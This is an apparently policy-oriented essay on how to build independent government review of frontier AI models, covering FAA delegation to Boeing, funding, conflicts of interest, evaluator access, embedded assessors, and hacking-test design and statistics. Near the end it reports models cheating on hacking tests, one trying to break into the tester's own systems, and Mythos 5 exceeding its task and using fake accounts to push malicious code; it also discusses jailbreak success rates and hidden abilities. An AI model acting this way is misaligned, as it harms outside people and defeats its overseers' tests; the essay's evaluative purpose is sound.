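The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers' staff for over 50 years, because they know the aircraft best. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme created in 2005, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 representatives, who dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing's managers. Boeing could pay the representatives' salaries under either system. An engineer who had worked under both told The Seattle Times that the older representatives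 knew they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The 2005 programme removed that fear but not the pressure from their employer.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91. The FAA office that supervised the company had about two dozen engineers. In Boeing's 2016 survey of employees who represented the FAA, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained about it.

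Some representatives noticed the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about the software activating repeatedly, but those concerns stayed inside Boeing. Four representatives also knew that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules often did not require them to.

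The committee's Democratic staff wrote this account, which is harsher than some others. A panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was broadly effective. But a technical review that included foreign regulators supports the staff's main points. It found signs of undue pressure on the representatives, obstacles to their talking to the FAA, and too few FAA engineers to supervise them.

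The FAA's own staff, whom Boeing did not pay, also came under pressure. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Paying reviewers with public money evidently doesn't protect a finding that a manager can set aside without explaining why.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each of the manufacturer's representatives, allowed them to speak to the FAA directly, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. It also required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. The FAA approved the smallest version of the plane, the MAX 7, only in August 2026, and Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) attributes much of the delay to requirements that Congress added after the crashes. The FAA still delegates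 some certification work to manufacturers. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, it gave Boeing back the power to certify individual new MAX and 787 aircraft as fit to fly, according to Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026).

The growth from 28 tasks to 79 is the part most likely to recur in AI. A government team with a deadline and too few people will be tempted to let the developer's engineers run one test, then several. The reviewer could guard against this by listing in advance the tests that only its own staff may run, and publishing any change to the list. The developer's engineers should also be able to contact the reviewer without going through their managers, because they may be the first to see a problem.

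### Four sources of money

Congress could fund the review from general taxation, as it funds CAISI. Developers would not directly control the budget, though they could lobby for cuts. The president and Congress would control it, and the 2025 plan to dismiss hundreds of NIST employees shows how quickly such funding can become uncertain.

A compulsory levy would divide the cost of review among large developers using a formula set in law. If their combined AI revenue were $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year. A developer would owe the same amount whether its model passed or failed, so it couldn't use the payment to pressure the reviewer. The United States already uses a similar levy to fund the non-profit board that inspects audit firms. Congress created the board after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and listed companies pay for most of it, roughly in proportion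 to their size. The weakness for AI is that few companies would pay. If one company earned half the industry's revenue, a fall in its revenue would also cut the reviewer's income, so the reviewer would need a reserve.

User fees charge the developer for each review. They are fair in that heavy users pay more, but they make the reviewer's income depend on how many models developers submit. This is dangerous in a voluntary system because a developer that dislikes the results can stop submitting models. Even compulsory fees can give an industry influence over its reviewer. American drug companies pay a large share of the cost of drug review, and the regulator negotiates its performance goals with them every five years before Congress renews the fees.

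A reviewer funded by philanthropy doesn't have to rely on developers or politicians for money. Hatheway wants a mix of public and charitable money, some of it redirected from existing technology subsidies, to fund a network of research institutes. But donors can lose interest, and a donor who made a fortune in technology may own shares in a developer. Charitable money seems better suited to second opinions and research than to a review the law requires every year.

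Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for standards. They suggest that the money could go through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that builds common benchmarks, and that developers could lend engineers to build the equipment. Each company would commit its money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in a single multi-year agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

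Equipment is less neutral than this division implies. If the shared software stops a model after 50 steps and a realistic attack takes 200, every model will look safe against it. Companies could pay for the software, but the testers would have to control its settings and keep some tests of their own. The ban on industry money for standards may be stricter than necessary. Read literally, it would exclude a levy, even though a levy gives the companies that pay it very little influence. Congress could still meet this condition by paying for standards from general taxation, which would cost relatively little. A levy could then pay for testing, keeping the larger expense off the public budget.

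### Whether strict rules would leave enough testers

One objection to strict conflict rules is that they would leave nobody to do the review. Hatheway writes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A review body that refused everyone with industry experience would be left mainly with recent graduates and with academics, some of whom depend on developers for computing power.

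This objection succeeds against a ban on hiring people who have worked for developers. Imagine a team of 20 testers, 12 of whom have worked for one of five developers in the past two years. A ban would remove all 12. If they only had to stay off their former employer's models, and came from the five companies in roughly equal numbers, each review would lose two or three people. This arrangement would fail if eight of the 12 came from the same company, so the review body would have to avoid recruiting too heavily from any one developer. The administration went further than recusal when it replaced CAISI's first choice of director because of earlier work for Anthropic. The case for strictness is stronger for a director, who can't easily step aside from a fifth of the work.

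The objection is much weaker against rules on shares and appointments. A rule that makes people sell their shares excludes only those who refuse, although some of them will be very good. People who cannot yet sell their stock would need a way to hand control of it to someone else, or would have to wait. In Gujarat, the existing auditors became more honest once the plants stopped choosing them and someone checked their work, so the regulator didn't need to find new ones.

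If testers must wait a year before joining a developer, a young researcher may turn down a two-year post because it means another year away from the best-paying employers in the field. The review body could pay testers while they wait. Half pay for a year after three years of work would add about a sixth to the cost of a tester's salary. The review body could also apply the wait only to developers whose models the person had tested, but there are so few developers that most testers would soon have tested models from all of them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest offering stable careers and scholarships in return for a period of service, so that fewer testers see the job as a step towards one at a developer. That would help in the long run, but students who started on such scholarships now would not be testing models for several years.

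## Getting access, staff and computing power

Well-paid, independent testers will still miss a danger if the developer doesn't give them the access they need to find it. With an ordinary account, they see only what a customer sees. They need more access to find out what the model could do without its safeguards, or whether the company noticed a problem months earlier and left it out of its published report.

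| Access | What reviewers can find out | Security it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What a normal user can get the model to do | Safe storage for any dangerous answers |
| A version with reduced safeguards | What someone could do after getting past the protections | Isolated computers, a few named users and a log of every session |
| Reasoning text, which the model writes before it answers | Whether the model suspects a test, or plans something it leaves out of its answer | The same, plus secrecy, because rivals could train their own models on the text |
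| Internal signals, the numbers inside the model as it works | Whether the model registers something, such as being in a test, without writing it down | Work on the developer's premises, or strong protection for a copy of the weights |
| Training records, including earlier versions of the model | When a behaviour began and whether training rewarded it | Work on the developer's premises, and a ban on passing anything to rivals |
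| The developer's own test results | Whether the company saw a problem and described it honestly | Controlled documents and confidentiality agreements |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people follow the written procedures, and what the testers have not thought to ask | Confidential notes, and protection for staff who speak |

Developers tend to guard the items lower in the table more closely, but the security risks don't rise in the same order. Thieves could do far more harm with a copy of the weights than with interview notes.

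### What deeper access adds

Ordinary queries can mislead a tester about a model's most dangerous abilities. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, so a tester who asked for an attack through a normal account would be measuring the older model. A model's performance also depends on the software around it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, warned that a weaker model with better software could outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Reviewers therefore need the developer's own agent software as well as the model.

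Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can examine their internal signals without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. But published weights don't come with training records or engineers who will answer questions.

The developer's own results can change a reviewer's conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version of the report called it plausible that the speedup exceeded two. METR read both versions and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the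 risk of catastrophe had been low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Earlier versions of a model matter when the danger arises before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its point about timing is sound for any danger from internal use, because a review just before release comes too late to prevent it.

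A review doesn't need every kind of access for every model. To judge whether a model can break into a hospital's network, testers mostly need a version with reduced safeguards, its reasoning text, the agent software and the developer's own hacking results. Internal signals and training records matter more if testers suspect the model is hiding its abilities.

Each extra kind of access also makes the reviewer a more attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of METR's computing credits. In May attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

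Testers also have to keep the model contained. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new practices for outside evaluators. The company developed them after two incidents that it blamed partly on poor operational security and partly on its models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A reviewer who removes a model's safeguards and gives it hacking tools needs containment at least as strong as the developer's.

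### What CAISI and AISI receive

A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "updated MOUs". Memorandums of understanding usually record what two parties intend without binding them. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply models with limited or no guardrails. Though small, CAISI can borrow people who know about biology or classified attacks through TRAINS, a group it oversees that draws on specialists from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

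CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations. Outsiders can't tell how thorough they were, because the government has not disclosed the details of the agreements and CAISI has published few of its results.

AISI also relies on developers' consent. Its access has been good enough for it to make important findings, such as its progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But in September 2026 the US government showed that it could easily interrupt that access.

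The Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had finished their own checks, according to a Politico report relayed by INFOX.ru's *США попросили OpenAI и Anthropic отложить доступ Британии к новым моделям ИИ* (2026). Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, includes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". The request may not fully explain why Anthropic has withheld models, since Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time within a month that the company had declined to submit one to AISI.

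On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. Reuters asked the companies and the administration for comment but had received none, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

If a model really can find new flaws in American systems, it is reasonable to argue for repairing those systems first. But AISI and CAISI could have tested at the same time, and AISI had made the most worrying progress against Fable 5. If the two governments test one after the other, either the second gets less time before the release or the public waits longer.

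### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic promised such evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These arrangements are voluntary and private, but they are the best guide to what a government team could ask for.

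Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The most detailed account of the terms, 春夏冬's Japanese-language *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), reports that Anthropic gave the six team members company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. The company withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the design of its models. It reasons that evaluators also work with its rivals, and that the design rarely matters for judging risk. The rest of METR's staff are not allowed to see the team's work.

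A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo is to investigate whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is to study the models' internal signals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered all four good choices but thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

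| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's overall risk, its incidents and its safeguards | A separate, agreed topic for each assessor |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to talk as they would to a colleague working on risk | Varies; Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Only within set categories, but Anthropic decides what falls into them | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information |
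| Publication | No veto; METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Ending the arrangement | No known limit on Anthropic's power to end it | Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks; no known protection against an earlier end |

Anthropic's terms are broader than OpenAI's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside management will see it in full.

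Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This unusual restriction prevents one person's misunderstanding from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI keep a correct warning out of the report. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

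Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The lack of standards is a fair defence of a first attempt, but Altman's promise in September was more specific than what OpenAI delivered.

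METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, which is broader than the fixed categories of redaction it announced in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list much of what was missing.

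Government officials can read trade secrets without publishing them, so redacting a report need not weaken their decision, though it does make the decision harder for the public to check. A review should therefore produce two versions of each report, a redacted one for the public and a full one for the officials who decide and for someone outside the agency who can challenge them.

The bigger weakness is that the developer can end the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR itself acknowledges the social ties. Gyges goes too far in calling the arrangement suspicious, since METR has used its access to publish conclusions less reassuring than Anthropic's own. In October, it agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk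 of catastrophe through misalignment, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic could have vetoed that review, which METR wrote under older terms, but removed nothing from it. But a company that tolerates criticism when the overall verdict is "low risk" may act differently when it is "high risk", which is when a review matters most.

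### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also have to feel safe talking to an evaluator. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced its assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out.

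The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider would need to see the communications and the policies to decide who is right. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for leaking secrets, even to a respected evaluator, but it can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext for dismissal. Either way, an OpenAI employee who noticed a problem the following week had good reason to wonder what was safe to tell METR.

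Apollo's list of approved OpenAI employees could help, because those on it know they may speak. But it also lets OpenAI choose whom Apollo hears from. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, so an employee who is not on the list cannot raise a concern about management in confidence. A government review could avoid this by publishing in advance which kinds of information any employee may give a reviewer and which few need clearance, such as customers' data. A law could then make it illegal to punish anyone who followed these rules.

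### What one review would take

Embedded projects give some idea of how much staff time this work takes. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 27 person-weeks on a single question. Apollo's team of six at OpenAI would put in just over 100 person-weeks in four months if everyone worked full time.

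A pre-deployment review would address narrower questions in less time. If each review had three teams of four testers, for hacking, biology and safeguards, plus two people for software and security, those 14 people would put in 56 person-weeks over four weeks. If five developers each submitted four models a year, the 20 reviews would take 1,120 person-weeks, or about 25 people working 45 weeks a year. But models will not arrive at even intervals, and the testers need time between reviews to build new tests. A staff of about 50 could handle three reviews at once with a few people free. At an assumed $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $15 million a year.

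The computing bill depends mostly on how long the testers let the model work. Suppose they set 200 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and 5 million tokens per attempt, for a total of 10 billion tokens. Another 20 very hard tasks, with ten attempts at each and 100 million tokens per attempt, add 20 billion. A million automated attempts to get past the safeguards, at 5,000 tokens each, add 5 billion. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, these 35 billion tokens cost $350,000. Testers usually improve their tools after seeing the first results, so the budget should cover three rounds, or about $1 million a review and $21 million a year.

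These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three. In this estimate, the very hard tasks account for more than half of the computing bill. A reviewer short of credits would be tempted to drop them first, even though they are the tasks most likely to reveal a new danger.

A total of $36 million a year is small for the industry but large for the agencies. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024, and the British government gave AISI's forerunner £100 million when it began in 2023. Britain appears to have taken the cost more seriously from the start, though what either body can spend now may be different.

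Pay is harder to fix than the total budget. In 2025 a legal ceiling kept most American civil servants' salaries below $200,000, and AISI advertised technical posts at up to £145,000. Leading developers were offering many research engineers over $300,000 at the time, plus shares. Some people will accept a lower salary to serve the public or to study every company's models, but an agency that needs 50 specialists cannot count on finding that many. CAISI can borrow staff through TRAINS if their home agencies will release them at short notice.

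A reviewer's own computers are useful mainly for research and for testing open-weight models. AISI, for example, can use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with over 5,000 Nvidia chips. A closed model normally runs on the developer's machines, so the developer controls how fast the tests can go and may be able to read the testers' questions. For classified tests, the government would need either a copy of the model in its own secure facility or a part of the developer's system that the company's staff cannot observe.

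The developer also has to set aside staff time to answer reviewers' questions. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, Anthropic gave it 110 pages of extra material and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. In a four-week review, a developer would have to answer the same questions about twice as fast. If it assigned only one busy engineer to answer them, it could use up most of the review period without refusing any request.

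### Access for one release at a time

If developers grant access separately for each release, reviewers have to negotiate again every few months, usually when the company is in a hurry to launch. Reviewers know that harsh findings may affect the next invitation, as Nguyen and colleagues warned. They also lose time setting up accounts and learning where the company keeps its records, and they can't easily see what happens between releases, such as the company already using a new model internally.

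Regular reviews of the whole company would reduce these problems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a voluntary review like this, which METR designed to repeat periodically whether or not a release is due. Participating developers supplied their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw reasoning text and non-public information about how the developers used and monitored AI. A government reviewer that did this twice a year would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived, and could use the weeks before release for testing.

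Regular access would still depend on developers' consent unless Congress made it a legal right. Such a law could let the reviewer make a written demand for any item in the table of access, and give the developer perhaps five working days to comply or file an objection with an independent official. The developer would have to keep training records and test results for a fixed period, and would face fines for withholding them. CAISI could then ask for an embarrassing document without worrying that the developer would refuse access to its next model, and the White House could not cut off access by asking a company to stop cooperating. An official who wanted to restrict the testing would have to give the agency an order to do so, which Congress could ask to see.

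The Great American AI Act draft would have given licensed verifiers much of this access. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish ideas by 15 December 2026 for government support of embedded evaluators, including money and access.

Developers can reasonably object to an unlimited right of access. A reviewer who visits five competitors could carry secrets between them, even unintentionally, and a central store of every developer's weights would be a very valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. The law could require the reviewer to explain why it needs each item, and to examine weights and training records on the developer's premises unless it has a specific reason to take a copy. Anthropic's treatment of model design is a sensible precedent, because the company withholds the information by default but can share it when relevant.

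An American law would not secure AISI's access. Britain could pass its own law, but in practice could enforce it only against companies that do business there, and a developer under pressure from Washington might delay its British launch instead. A formal agreement between the two governments to test models at the same time would probably do more to secure access.

A legal right to records also cannot make people candid. Employees who expect officials to read their messages may write fewer, and company lawyers may start editing test reports before anyone files them. The reviewer should therefore use this right mainly to check what it has learned from its own tests and voluntary conversations, and keep compulsory demands for cases where the answers do not match.

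## Running tests that can support a release decision

A reviewer with good access still has to turn test scores into advice officials can act on. The reviewer starts by stating the harm and ends by making a recommendation, and a mistake at any stage can make the recommendation worthless.

A joint American and British test from July 2026 covers most of the stages. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking abilities, carried out with AISI. The two bodies had no power over Moonshot, and they set no pass mark and made no recommendation about the weights. A review would have to add a pass mark and a recommendation before it could support a release decision.

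### From a harm to a pass mark

"Good at hacking" is too vague to test, so testers need a description of the harm that specifies the attacker, the target and the damage. For example, someone with ordinary computer skills might use the model to take over a small hospital's network and shut it down. To test for this, testers have to measure whether the model can carry out whole attacks with little human help. They would learn almost nothing from giving it a quiz about computer security.

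AISI and CAISI relied on two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for each milestone, from crashing the software to running any code on the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

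The Last Ones is closer to the hospital example because it tests a whole attack, but it begins after the break-in, when the attacker already has access to one part of the network. The network has no defenders, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route to the goal. CAISI therefore concludes only that a model that completes the test can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when someone directs it and gives it initial access. Testers would need a network with defenders to find out whether a model could beat a competent security team.

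Kimi K3 completed the attack on the simulated network in The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never took full control of V8 by running code of its choice, which the most capable models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws. An official who chose the pass mark after seeing these scores could have failed Kimi K3 by setting it at "no complete attack on the simulated network" or passed it by setting it at "no full control of V8".

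The reviewer should therefore write down the mark, the number of attempts and the computing budget before testing starts. If the mark is secret, officials could publish a digital fingerprint of the document, which would reveal nothing about its contents but would later prove that nobody had altered it.

### Getting the model's best performance

Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model is able to do it. A failure may mean the model lacks the ability, but it could also result from weak elicitation, a broken tool or a refusal.

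A model's test results can depend on how many tokens it is allowed to use. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, describes six hacking tasks that each take a human expert more than eight hours. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare new results with old ones. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt.

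Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first Mythos model, is a messier and probably more typical case. In April it finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, but it could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding much from the failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial ones. By May AISI had a newer version, which finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The April version may have been unable to do it, but a certificate that Mythos Preview could not attack this network would have been out of date within weeks.

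The token budget is the easiest part of elicitation to get right, if there is money for it. Testers can plot the score against the number of tokens and raise the budget until the score stops rising. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the limit that AISI and CAISI also used for Kimi K3, so scores at that limit are minimums. AISI has released software that runs more attempts where a result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise, which saves money for the hardest tasks.

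Prompt wording also affects scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt the developer recommended. A team has stopped too early if a second team can easily beat its score in two days.

### Testing the safeguards

Testers should measure a model's abilities with as many safeguards off as possible, then test the safeguards in the form customers will get. CAISI did roughly this for the American models in its GLM-5.2 report. It turned off the filters around the models to test their abilities, then turned the filters back on to see what they blocked.

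The same report shows that testing only openly malicious requests can make a model's safeguards look much stronger than they are. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose, even over exchanges of up to 300 messages. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks either.

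A high blocking rate can also sound better than it is, because an attacker can keep trying. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it blocks 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. An attacker needs only 69 attempts for an even chance of success. If the safeguard blocks 99.9%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000.

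Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from refusals, and a trick that has worked once will often work again, so one success may lead to hundreds more. But sending the same blocked request 100 times may fail every time, and a developer can close an account after ten suspicious requests. One success is also rarely a whole attack. If an attacker needed 20 forbidden answers and had to get each past the filter separately, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, it would take about 2,000 attempts on average. A reviewer therefore learns little from a figure like the 99% that Anthropic gave for its repair to Fable 5 without knowing what counted as an attempt.

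The time a skilled person needs to get past a safeguard is usually a more informative measure. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get past some protection on every system they tested. Several hours of expert work will deter many casual criminals but not a foreign intelligence service, so the reviewer has to judge the result against the attacker named at the start.

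### Comparing the model with what attackers already have

A release adds to the danger only if it gives attackers something they could not easily get before. Whether Kimi K3 does so depends on which models it is compared with. Four public models had already finished The Last Ones, and the best of them did so in six or seven of ten attempts. But all four were closed, and AISI and CAISI had tested American closed models with their filters off. An attacker using the public versions would have to get past those filters first.

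Nobody can keep filters on a model whose weights are public, so the fairer comparison is with the best open-weight model then available, GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average and scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and scored 24%. Publishing Kimi K3's weights would therefore give attackers a better tool than any they could already run without restrictions. That advantage might not last long. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

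In biology, reviewers often need to know how much a model helps a person, which comparing models with each other cannot show. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discuss "human uplift" studies, which measure how people perform with AI relative to the status quo, usually in a randomised trial. One group might attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model and another with only an internet search.

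These trials need a lot of people. If 14 of 40 people succeed with the model and 8 of 40 succeed without it, the difference is 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +34, so the trial can't rule out that the model made no difference. A trial large enough to settle the question could take months, so reviewers would have to run it on an earlier model and use quicker tests to judge how much the new one differs. The official American method is also unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February.

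### Reporting the uncertainty

Kimi K3 succeeded at none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, but its true success rate could still be above zero. If *p* is the chance of success in one trial, the chance of no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with such a record. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*.

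If a model fails all of 41 trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 7%. If it fails all of ten trials, the bound is 26% by the exact formula, or 30% by the shortcut of dividing three by the number of trials. A reviewer who wants to claim that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time needs about 300 trials without a success.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but the 41 tasks are not. They all involve the same software, some are much harder than others, and a single fault in the testers' setup could spoil every one. The 7% bound is therefore informative about similar tasks under similar conditions, but provides little information about hacking in general. Ten attempts at one simulated network similarly show how much results vary by chance on that network, but not how the model would do on a different one. Even on that network, one success in ten attempts is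 compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

To compare models that were given different tests, CAISI uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). CAISI rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points stronger should succeed about 91% of the time. The method assumes that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all models, so a model with one unusual and dangerous skill may get an unremarkable overall score. Kimi K3's estimate is less certain than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench.

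Published error bars usually leave out the effect of changes in the test setup. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives that model 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. The Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later gives GLM-5.2 24% on the same test. The gap could be due to chance or to a small change in the setup, which the standard error doesn't cover. A reviewer should run the main tests under at least two setups and report the full range of results.

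### How good-looking results mislead

Some tests have become too easy. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, all five models scored between 95% and 100% on three mathematics tests, but ExploitBench scores, reported for four of them, ranged from 21% to 57%. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index warning that tests meant to last for years are "saturated in months". A saturated hacking test can still show that a model is dangerous, but not how much more dangerous it is than the last one.

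Models can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. NIST found that GPT-5 had solved three of 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark by looking up the answers online. AISI has reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. In one case, a setup mistake made the test impossible to solve, and the model kept trying until it had run code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Testers therefore have to review what the model did before they count a success.

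Cutting off the internet would prevent some of this cheating, but real attackers have internet access. AISI left it on for that reason when it tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and did things that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it resumed most of its testing around the end of September with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. The new arrangement is safer, but some scores may now understate what an attacker with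 full internet access could do.

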